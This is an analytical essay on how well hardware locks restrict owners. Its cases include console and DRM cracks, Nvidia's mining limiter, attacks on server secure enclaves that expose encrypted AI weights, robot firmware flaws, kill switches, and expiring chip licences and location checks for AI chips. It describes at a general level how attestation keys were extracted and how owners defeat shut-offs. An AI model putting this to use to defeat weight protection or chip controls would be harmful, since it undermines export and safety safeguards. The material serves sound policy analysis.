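Microsoft's Chen (2019) explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the Xbox One's designers treated everything the console read from its own storage, disk or memory as untrusted, since the owner might have tampered with it. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares the job to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory. Designers of ordinary PC security have an easier task, because they can assume the owner is the person they are protecting.

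The economics also favour the attackers, because many people can share one break. A break that costs $500,000 is too expensive for one hobbyist but comes to $5 each for 100,000 people. Entertainment can easily attract that many users. According to TechPowerUp, Irdeto, the company behind the games lock Denuvo, counted 355,664 downloads of one sports game in the two weeks after its release. Pirates had cracked the game on the first day. Irdeto benefits from large figures because it sells protection against piracy, but even with a tenth as many users, a $500,000 break would cost about $14 each.

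Users may also have to spend something to apply the break to their own device. If that costs A, each user pays

C/N + A

For a film, A is close to zero, because one person removes the lock and everyone else downloads the result. For a robot it may be much higher. Suppose the first break costs $500,000 and each owner then needs $2,000 of equipment and labour to open their own robot. Split among 100,000 owners, the first break adds only $5 each, for a total of $2,005, but the total can't fall below $2,000 however many owners share it. A robot maker can therefore gain a lot by giving every robot its own keys, so that the keys extracted from one robot don't help to open another.

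Separate keys protect encrypted weights much less because, as with a film, a single owner who extracts the weights can post the file for everyone.

The formula leaves out who pays C. A hundred thousand strangers seldom put $5 each into a fund, so somebody has to break the lock first, for money, status or amusement. Few people have the skill, and a lock can survive for years because none of them is interested in it. An army can easily pay the full $500,000 by itself.

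### How long locks have lasted

The table gives the time from each lock's launch to a public break.

| Lock | Launch | Public break | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | November 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years |
| Original Xbox | November 2001 | Spring 2002 | About 6 months |
| Blu-ray's AACS | June 2006 | January 2007 | About 7 months |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | Nearly 4 years |
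| Xbox One, first model | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | About 13 months |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | February 2021 | August 2021 in part, May 2022 in full | 6 to 15 months |
| Denuvo, first version | 2014 | 2014 | About a month |
| Denuvo, 2016 version | 2016 | 2017 | About 18 months |

DVD encryption failed after programmers recovered a key from a software player that protected it poorly. The film industry could have left that key off future discs, but the encryption was so weak that people soon calculated other keys.

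The designers of AACS, the lock on Blu-ray discs, planned for leaks. Each licensed player had its own set of keys. Every new disc carried a block of data from which only players that had not been revoked could work out the disc's key, so the licensing body could stop a compromised player from playing future discs. Hackers still extracted keys from players within months. The licensing body replaced the leaked keys in spring 2007, and someone recovered the replacement from an advance copy about a week before the new discs reached shops. Revocation also had no effect on discs already sold. A model developer could similarly refuse to send new weights to a robot with a leaked key, but could not take back weights the robot had already decrypted.

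Attackers quickly broke the first Xbox's security, and Microsoft may have made this more likely by locking out too much. Steil explains in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that Microsoft used one system to block pirated games, unlicensed software and Linux. This simplified the design, but it gave three groups of attackers the same target, and many of them weren't interested in piracy. A robot maker would repeat the mistake if it used one lock to stop weapons, independent repairs and students' experiments.

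Microsoft did much better with the Xbox One. In 2019 Chen said that nobody had cracked it for piracy or cheating in almost six years. He said the same of Sony's PlayStation 4, although people were already running copied games on some PS4s with older firmware. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes a design in which Microsoft signed and protected each layer of software separately and kept changing the keys, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt the next. Starting in 2016, Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console's main protections.

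In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he could defeat the Xbox One's boot ROM, the one piece of critical code that Microsoft could not replace. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) recounts that Gaasedelen interrupted the processor's voltage twice, with precise timing, and then ran his own code. The method makes it possible to run unsigned software at every level of the console and to decrypt its games and firmware. No update can fix the flaw because it is in the silicon.

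TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) reports that this break works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use. Microsoft had stopped making Xbox One consoles by the end of 2020, so the lock outlasted the product's commercial life. This is the best evidence that a company can keep the owners of a mass-market device from breaking its lock for a long time. Doing so took a custom chip and a business that could spread the cost over tens of millions of consoles, which few robot makers have.

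### Nvidia's mining limiter

Most of these locks control which software or discs a device accepts. Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for an AI chip that blocks a forbidden use, because it was meant to restrict what people computed. In February 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran them at about half speed. Nvidia wanted large miners to buy its specialised mining cards instead (Harmer 2022, *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*).

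Nvidia undid the first version of its mining limiter by accidentally releasing a driver without it, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. It then put an improved limiter on most of its new cards. By August 2021, the mining company NiceHash had restored mining to 70% of full speed. Another program used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates NiceHash's full unlock to May 7, 2022. The unlock covered all but two of the limited cards, and outside testers confirmed that it worked.

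The limiter partly worked, because it slowed miners for most of the time that mattered before Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022. But the case is discouraging for anyone who wants a chip to detect forbidden AI work. Miners could disguise Ethereum mining even though it is one repetitive calculation with a published definition. Training a model for weapons work uses the same matrix multiplications as training one for medicine, so a chip would have far less to detect. NiceHash also shows that a company can pay C without a fund, because one that earns fees from thousands of miners can treat breaking the limiter as an investment.

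### What a temporary lock is worth

Denuvo makes a game's program difficult to analyse and alter. Publishers use it mainly to protect the first weeks of sales, so they do not need the protection to last forever. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how pirates regained the advantage in 2017 and again in 2019, each time until Denuvo improved. From 2020 to 2025 most protected games stayed uncracked, and the rest were cracked well after release. Apparently only two people were trying to crack Denuvo in those years, one after the other.

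In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a way to bypass Denuvo without removing it from the game. Its software runs underneath Windows and answers Denuvo's checks with false information. Users first had to switch off important security features on their computers, which made the method riskier than a normal crack, but many accepted the risk. Pirates released *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its launch in 2026. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* reports that a pirated copy of *Pragmata* was available before its official launch. Irdeto promised countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses*.

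In September 2026 Denuvo also sued an unidentified person known as voices38 in California over cracks for 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that voices38 released more cracks after Denuvo had listed those games, and replied that everything would "continue as normal". But before the end of the month, a group that made the newer kind of bypass had reportedly shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern (TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026)). When so few people can break a lock, scaring off one group may keep it effective for longer. Bypasses that people have already downloaded will still work on the versions of the games they were made for.

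William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue Denuvo protects. His sample was 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Pirates cracked some within days and others much later, and Volckmann explains in a passage quoted by TweakTown that he used the randomness of this timing to make his estimate.

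A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%, according to a study reported in Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After 12 weeks a crack made almost no difference, because most games were earning little by then. Press accounts give different figures for the average loss, with 19% in Slashdot and 15% in heise online's *Games*, which also gives a median of 20%.

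On these figures, a publisher that expects a game to earn $50 million would lose $10 million to a crack in the first week but $2.5 million to one after six weeks. Delaying the crack would save $7.5 million, even though the lock eventually failed. The estimate is inexact because Volckmann had no sales records and used Steam reviews and player counts instead. Pirates may also crack the most popular games first, in which case the timing is not purely chance. But the pattern is plausible for any product that earns most of its money soon after release.

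### Protected hardware in server chips

A developer that sends encrypted weights to a customer's server would rely on protected hardware made by Intel, AMD or Nvidia. This technology was built for a different use, cloud computing. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that it can keep a cloud company from seeing what its customers compute and can prove to those customers that their own code ran. Two attacks published in 2025 showed that it may offer little protection against someone who can open the machine.

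Both attacks place a small device between a server's memory and the slot it plugs into. Researchers at KU Leuven built theirs, Battering RAM, for less than €50. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand equipment to attack the newer DDR5 memory for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, and companies that relied on the hardware had dismissed these attacks as too expensive to matter.

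The attacks work because, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result until the key changes. An observer cannot read the data directly but can learn to recognise values that recur. Intel's older protected hardware for PCs resisted this by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues note that it could protect only 512 megabytes, and chip makers gave up the stronger design to protect up to a terabyte.

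The attack on attestation is the most serious for encrypted weights. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel attestation keys from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false reports for software running without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. A developer's server would have accepted such reports and sent the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker needs control of the operating system and access to the hardware, but a customer who owns the server has both.

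AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it never designed the protection to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. The companies have a reasonable case, since they sell these chips mainly for guarded data centres, where few people can insert a device unnoticed. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the weakness will remain for the life of the servers.

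Some users of protected hardware have responded by releasing secrets only to machines in a known cloud data centre, or only to particular processors on an approved list. A model developer could do the same, and this would probably defeat most attacks of this kind. But the developer would have to trust a cloud company to keep the customer away from the hardware, so the approach would not work for a ministry that insists on using its own server room.

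A guarded building does not stop attacks made through software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which extracted the secret each chip uses to derive its attestation keys. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, researchers recovered model weights from protected hardware in 2024 by studying patterns in its encrypted memory.

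### Phones and robots

Many developers protect their models much less carefully than chip makers protect their processors. Phone apps often include a small model, for example to recognise faces or read bank cards. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) found that apps often protected these models weakly or not at all. An app has to decrypt an encrypted model in the phone's memory to use it, and the researchers copied models from there with simple methods on their own phone.

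The researchers extracted 18 different models, which appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of all the apps that protected their models. App makers often buy the same model from the same supplier, so extracting one model can expose many apps. The study is more than six years old, and some companies will have improved their protection since, but any app that decrypts a model into ordinary memory still leaves it open to extraction.

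Robots have had basic security flaws too. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one in several Unitree robots, including the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot. The robots relied on encryption keys written into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July. NIST's vulnerability record lists the flaw as use of a hard-coded cryptographic key. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying. On September 29 the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

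Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree had also used a single key to encrypt configuration files on every G1 they checked, so breaking into one robot exposed the rest. In the formula, this makes N the whole fleet and A almost zero. They still called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which reflects the weakness of competitors' security more than the strength of Unitree's. Their comparison table also lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which their own findings contradict.

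Unitree handled a second set of flaws better. Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying the G1, which costs around $20,000, and found new ways to take control of it. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree paid him $5,000 and fixed the part of the problem on its own servers within about two months. The flaws in the robot's firmware are harder to fix. The Hacker News could not verify which firmware versions were fixed (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

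The researchers were mainly worried about strangers hijacking other people's robots, but an owner could use the same flaws to remove a restriction. Laflamme wrote that an attacker could replace the G1's onboard models and disable collision detection and other safety checks. An owner could disable a check for forbidden attachments in the same way. Makris warned that an attacker could stop a robot from installing new firmware, so an owner could presumably keep the manufacturer from fixing the flaws.

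These flaws do not show that every robot lock is weak, because Unitree does not seem to have designed its firmware to enforce rules against owners. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also found large differences between manufacturers. One platform has signed firmware and a separate encryption key for each device, while another has no published security audit. Even the better platform has drawn far less attention from hackers than the Xbox One did.

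### Early sales and single uses

A lock that works well enough for a game publisher can be a poor safeguard against a dangerous use, because the publisher can tolerate a few failures, while a single dangerous use can do serious harm. If 1,000 people want to pirate a game and a lock stops 99% of them, the publisher loses at most ten sales and will hardly notice. If 1,000 owners want to arm a robot and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the lock, about ten will succeed, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If one of them shares the method, far more than ten will succeed.

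Who breaks the lock also matters more with an armed robot than with a game. A pirate who gives up after an hour may buy the game, and the publisher does not care which pirates give up. The robot owners who keep trying are likely to be those with the most money or the strongest motive, and they may include the ones the developer most wanted to stop.

Locks on robots also need to last longer than DRM on games. A game earns most of its revenue in its first 12 weeks, so a crack in the fourth month costs the publisher almost nothing. A robot unlocked in its fourth year is as dangerous as one unlocked in its first week, and perhaps more dangerous if the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

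Encrypted weights fall somewhere between the two, because an attacker gains little by extracting them once another developer has published a similar model. A lock that holds until then delays misuse for about as long as any lock could. The delay can help if defenders use it, for instance to fix software that the model could help attack.

Partial protection is also useful when the harm grows with the number of violators. A lock that keeps 990 of 1,000 small firms from using a cheap robot for covert surveillance prevents most of the harm. Partial protection is much less useful against uses such as making a biological weapon, where one success could be catastrophic.

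## Remote shut-off and permissions that expire

A lock on a device has to withstand everything the owner tries. A manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by supplying something the device needs, such as a satellite signal or a speech model, from its own equipment. It can then cut off a customer by refusing service, and the customer gains little by opening the device because the missing part isn't inside. This doesn't work for a machine that runs on its own, because the owner already has everything it needs.

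### Commands, services and permissions

A manufacturer can send a machine a kill command that makes its firmware shut it down. The manufacturer can instead design the machine to need an online service, and withdraw the service from anyone who breaks the rules. Or it can issue a permission that expires after a set time or amount of use, and decline to renew it.

These designs behave very differently when the machine loses its connection or the manufacturer goes out of business.

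| Design | If the owner cuts the connection | How the owner might defeat it | If the manufacturer closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill command | The machine keeps working | Stay offline or block the command | The machine keeps working |
| Necessary service | The machine stops at once | Build or buy a substitute for the service | The machine stops |
| Expiring permission | The machine works until the permission runs out | Reset the counter or forge a permission | The machine stops when the permission runs out |

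An owner who expects a kill command can block it by unplugging the network cable, so it works best against people who don't know about it or who need the connection for something else. Dependence on a service is harder to escape, but it also stops an honest owner who has a poor signal. Expiring permissions are a compromise, because they let a robot in a remote field work for weeks without contact but eventually stop a stolen one.

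### Looted tractors and battlefield internet

In spring 2022, Russian troops looted 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found they could not use any of them. The dealership had locked the machines remotely, according to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, and their GPS signals led to a Chechen village. The story relies on one Ukrainian businessman, and reports differ on how many machines were disabled. Reichenberger (2022) wrote in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* that the shut-off had disabled "some of the equipment".

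Even if the lock stopped only some of the machines, it affected people whom no Ukrainian court could reach. The dealership ran little risk of locking the wrong machine, because it knew exactly which ones the troops had taken. But the thieves could still sell a locked combine for parts. Farmers already in dispute with Deere over repairs might also have noticed that a dealer could lock a customer's machine in the same way.

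SpaceX has more control over users of Starlink, its satellite internet service, because a terminal is useless without the service. By early 2026 Russia had reportedly deployed thousands of terminals in Ukraine. SpaceX could not cut off service to the whole area because Ukrainian forces used the same network, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Insider's *No connection* describes a sharp rise in Starlink use by Russian drone operators. By January 31, it reports, Ukraine had introduced a speed limit that blocked the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. On February 2 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian users would register their terminals on a whitelist and that every other terminal in the country would lose service. SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on February 5.

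The speed limit was meant to stop terminals from being used to fly drones, and it relied on speed, which the network could measure. The whitelist instead restricted who could use a terminal. Lawful users had to identify themselves, so SpaceX did not have to find the Russian users. The whitelist could still fail if a lawful user registered a terminal for someone else.

Ukrainian brigades told Euromaidan Press that Russian Starlink terminals "became just bricks" (*Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*). A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian attacks had fallen in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, its most successful offensive since summer 2023. Most of these reports come from the Ukrainian side, and the timing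 does not prove that the cut-off caused the advance. But Russian military bloggers also complained about losing access, according to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*.

The advantage may have been brief. The Polish research institute OSW (2026) reported that Russian forces had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days. On February 9, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own satellite terminals to the front. SpaceX took a valuable service from an army almost at once, which no licence could have done, but the army began to replace it within four days.

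Beskrestnov also said that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time, so probably few were wrongly cut off. Ukraine still has to trust SpaceX with the power to shut off its terminals. An American military communications engineer told Euromaidan Press that the country should reduce its reliance on Starlink in case the company and its owner, Elon Musk, prove unreliable.

### Consoles, a vacuum cleaner and a children's robot

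In June 2025, Nintendo began banning Switch 2 consoles from its online services after their owners used MIG cartridges, which hold a memory card and can run copied games. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* reports that a ban survives a factory reset, but the console can still play games offline. The owner loses online play, the shop and game updates, according to Wccftech's *Nintendo Swiftly Wields the Ban Hammer Against Switch 2 Flashcart Users*. The console also cannot redeem Game-Key Cards, which unlock a download rather than containing the full game.

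Nintendo banned the consoles but reportedly not the owners' accounts. Someone who used a MIG cartridge could therefore sell the banned console and keep the account, and Nintendo Life (2025) reported that the policy was creating a problem for second-hand buyers. Unlike a contract, the ban affects whoever has the console, so a shut-off can restrict later owners more easily than the law can, even if they have done nothing wrong.

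Nintendo also had trouble telling a forbidden use from a harmless one. Android Authority described bans on people who said they had used the cartridge only to play backups of games they owned, a use that generally had not led to a ban on the older Switch. Nintendo also banned a person who had downloaded updates for four used games, then lifted the ban, according to Insider Gaming's *Nintendo Switch 2 Used Games Ban Surfaces, But There’s a Perfect Explanation*. Nintendo could correct that mistake just by restoring the console's access, but a machine that has stopped completely may need a repair.

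Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that an engineer named Harishankar blocked his iLife A11 robot vacuum from sending data to its manufacturer, after which it stopped working and needed several repairs. Technicians reset the firmware and got the vacuum running on an open network, but it stopped again on his home network. Harishankar found a kill command in the vacuum's logs. He then used custom hardware and Python scripts to get the vacuum working offline.

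Harishankar did not know whether someone had meant to punish him or a program had reacted automatically to the missing data. Either way, his vacuum stopped because he had protected his privacy, not because he had used it to do harm. The case also shows that a skilled owner can get around a kill command by replacing the control software if the hardware still works, as the vacuum's motors and sensors did. Most owners could not have done this and would have bought another vacuum.

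Moxie, a robot that talks with children, relied much more on its maker, Embodied. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days (Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024)). An investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. According to AppleInsider, Embodied told customers that Moxie could not run offline. Parents had paid several hundred dollars for the robot.

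The servers stayed on until January 30, 2025, which left time for a workaround. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* describes OpenMoxie, a program that lets owners run a server on their own computers and keep using some of the robot's activities. It works only with robots that received a particular update before the shutdown. *OpenMoxie Release* warned owners to follow every step carefully because there was no customer support.

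Embodied's closure threatened to cut off every customer's service, although none had broken a rule. A company can prepare for its own failure by letting owners run the service themselves, as OpenMoxie does, but owners can then ignore any restrictions the service enforced. The company could also arrange for another organisation to take over the servers, which would keep the restrictions in place if somebody paid for the work.

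### A permission with a counter in the chip

An AI chip can run without its manufacturer's servers, so a government that wants to stop smuggled chips from working would need the manufacturer to make them depend on something outside the chip. Bill Foster, a US congressman who once designed chips as a scientist, told Reuters in 2025 that he was preparing a bill on this. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for keeping them from starting without a proper export licence.

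Offline licensing is a way to do this with expiring permissions. A simple version would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, the licensor's public key, and a counter that keeps its value when the power is off. The licensor could be the manufacturer or a government office.
2. The owner applies for permission to use the chip, and the licensor checks who the owner is and where the chip should be.
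3. The licensor signs a short message that contains the chip's number, a serial number and an amount of use, such as 720 hours. The owner can carry the message to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip never has to go online.
4. The chip checks the signature. It also checks that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted, because otherwise the owner could load the same permission again and again.
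5. The chip sets its counter to 720 hours and counts down while it runs.
6. Before the counter reaches zero, the owner applies for another permission. The licensor signs one or does nothing. If it does nothing, the chip stops at zero, or slows down so much that it is of little use.

The owner cannot block a refusal, because the licensor sends nothing.

Suppose a data centre loads 30-day permissions into 1,000 chips at the start of June 1 and secretly sells the chips on June 5. The licensor finds out on the evening of June 10 and refuses any renewal. If the chips run day and night, they stop at the end of June 30, after 20 more days of unauthorised use. As long as the counter works, the buyer can get at most 30 days of use from each chip after a refusal, and gets that much only if the refusal comes just after a renewal.

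This limits running time rather than setting a deadline, so a buyer who runs the chips for only eight hours a day can spread the 720 hours over 90 days. A clock inside the chip would set a firm date, but it needs a battery, and the owner may be able to stop it or turn it back. The remaining use can also be substantial, since 1,000 chips with 720 hours each can do 720,000 chip-hours of computing.

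Slow detection weakens the system more than long permissions do. If the licensor needs D days to discover the sale and each permission lasts L days, the buyer can run the chips continuously for up to

D + L

days. With 180 days to discovery and 30-day permissions, that comes to 210 days. Permissions of only seven days would reduce it to 187. They would also make honest owners apply more than four times as often, and their chips would stop sooner if the licensor's system failed. If the licensor never discovers the sale, the original owner can keep renewing on the buyer's behalf.

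In 2024, James Petrie described a firmware version of offline licensing and argued that manufacturers might be able to add it to some existing chips through an update. He acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it, but expected them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is plausible, because the attacker has to reset each chip's counter separately. But an attacker who steals the licensor's signing key can issue permissions for any chip without doing this work.

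Even a perfect counter would not enforce most use restrictions, because it measures how long a chip runs, not what the chip computes. The licensor can only decide whom to trust with a chip and review that decision every 30 days.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could shorten D. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that smuggled chips pass through many countries and companies, and that the US Commerce Department's export office has too few resources to track them. Officials could instead use the chip itself to verify its approximate location.

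The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres. If a smuggler moves the chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, a server in Singapore will wait at least 25 milliseconds. To make the chip appear closer, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put it in a computer near the server.

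The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two neighbouring data centres. Dorsey (2026) reported in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The US Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some form of tracking, which could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department could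 choose inspections instead of location checks and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training but makes the sound practical objection that owners could prepare for the "periodic" inspections in the committee's text if they knew when inspectors were coming.

As of December 4, 2026, the act was close to passing but not yet law. The previous day, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, as leaders of both chambers had already agreed. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), however, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs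 the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

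Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On November 30, the company said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and already covers more than 100,000 of them. Nvidia can impose this requirement on cloud companies that want more chips, but smugglers have no reason to install the software, so the most useful sign of smuggling may be a chip that stops reporting.

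### The argument over kill switches

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible "backdoors" (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely.

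A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's case against kill switches in a blog post. He argued that any built-in shut-off is a weakness that hostile hackers will try to find, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws. He said the features that let people find or erase a lost phone are different because the owner controls them.

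Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but the security argument is strong. If one key can stop a million chips, a thief who steals it can shut down chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. Expiring permissions reduce this danger because a thief with the signing key can extend permissions but cannot cancel those already in the chips. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the counters ran out, which could give owners weeks to respond. The licensor can also divide its signing power among several organisations, so that a thief would have to steal from more than one of them to sign permissions.

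These precautions against hackers do less to address distrust of the seller. A foreign hospital may still worry that the US government will refuse to renew its permission during a trade dispute. China questioned the H20 even though no American law required a kill switch and Nvidia said the chip had none, so a seller's denial may not reassure every buyer. China's questions are imperfect evidence of how other buyers would react, though, because Chinese officials also want companies to buy domestic chips.

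Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it would not require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring features that hinder a chip's functions, including kill switches and geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area. The group adds that a location check would not be a backdoor, because the software would be transparent and under the owner's control, and would use channels Nvidia already has for managing chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft also prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity and left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. The sponsors argued in U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) that better security could allow larger shipments to more countries, which would give foreign buyers something in return.

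This is a good defence of location checks, but it avoids the objection to shut-offs by omitting them. If a check finds a chip in the wrong country, the government can prosecute the smuggler or refuse the next shipment, but the chip keeps running. Letting owners inspect the tracking software and reject updates gives buyers more reason to trust it, but also lets dishonest buyers disable it.

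## Right to repair and the law on breaking locks

Owners can break the law by getting past a lock, even for a harmless reason. In the United States, the main rule is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 mainly to stop people from copying films and music. It can help developers more than a contract because it applies to people who never agreed to any terms. Manufacturers have also used it to keep repair work for themselves and their dealers, and repair laws now limit some of their locks.

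### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 forbids circumventing, or getting past, a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately forbids making or selling tools, or offering services, designed mainly for circumvention. A court can award $200 to $2,500 per violation without proof of loss. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* adds that criminal penalties include fines of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison, although these apply only to wilful violations for commercial or financial gain.

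Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides which uses to exempt. An exemption lapses unless someone asks for its renewal. Farmers have had one for repairing tractors since 2015, and iFixit, which campaigns for repair rights, has helped win others for products from phones to McFlurry machines.

These exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention, because Congress gave the Librarian no power to lift the ban on tools. A mechanic who writes a program to unlock her own tractor may use it, but if she sells it to a neighbour, the manufacturer can sue her. Unlocking the neighbour's tractor for a fee may also be risky, because the ban on tools covers services too, and the Copyright Office has not settled when a paid repair counts as one. The exemptions are therefore most useful to the few owners who can write their own tools.

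The exemption for consumer devices probably covers a household robot, but only for diagnosis, maintenance and repair, so it would not excuse an owner who unlocked the robot to mount a gun. Boston Dynamics sells its walking robot, Spot, mainly to businesses and public agencies, so Spot's owners would probably have to rely on the exemption for motorised land vehicles and persuade a court that Spot is one. That exemption also allows "lawful modification", so if it applied, it might protect an owner who armed a robot where no law forbids it.

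### Garage doors and toner cartridges

Two appeals courts limited section 1201 in 2004, after manufacturers tried to use it against makers of compatible products. Chamberlain sold garage-door openers whose remote controls sent a different code each time, and Skylink sold a universal remote that got around the changing codes. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because homeowners were entitled to use the software in their own openers. It held that section 1201 applies only where the access is reasonably connected to something that copyright protects. But Chamberlain had not told its customers to avoid other remotes, so the court did not have to decide whether a term of sale forbidding them could have changed the result.

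*Lexmark v. Static Control* concerned a chip that let Lexmark's printers recognise approved toner cartridges. Static Control sold a chip that passed the same check. The Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, thought the small program on Lexmark's chip was probably too functional for copyright. The larger program in the printer was copyrighted, but anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory. The check therefore controlled use of the printer, not access to the program.

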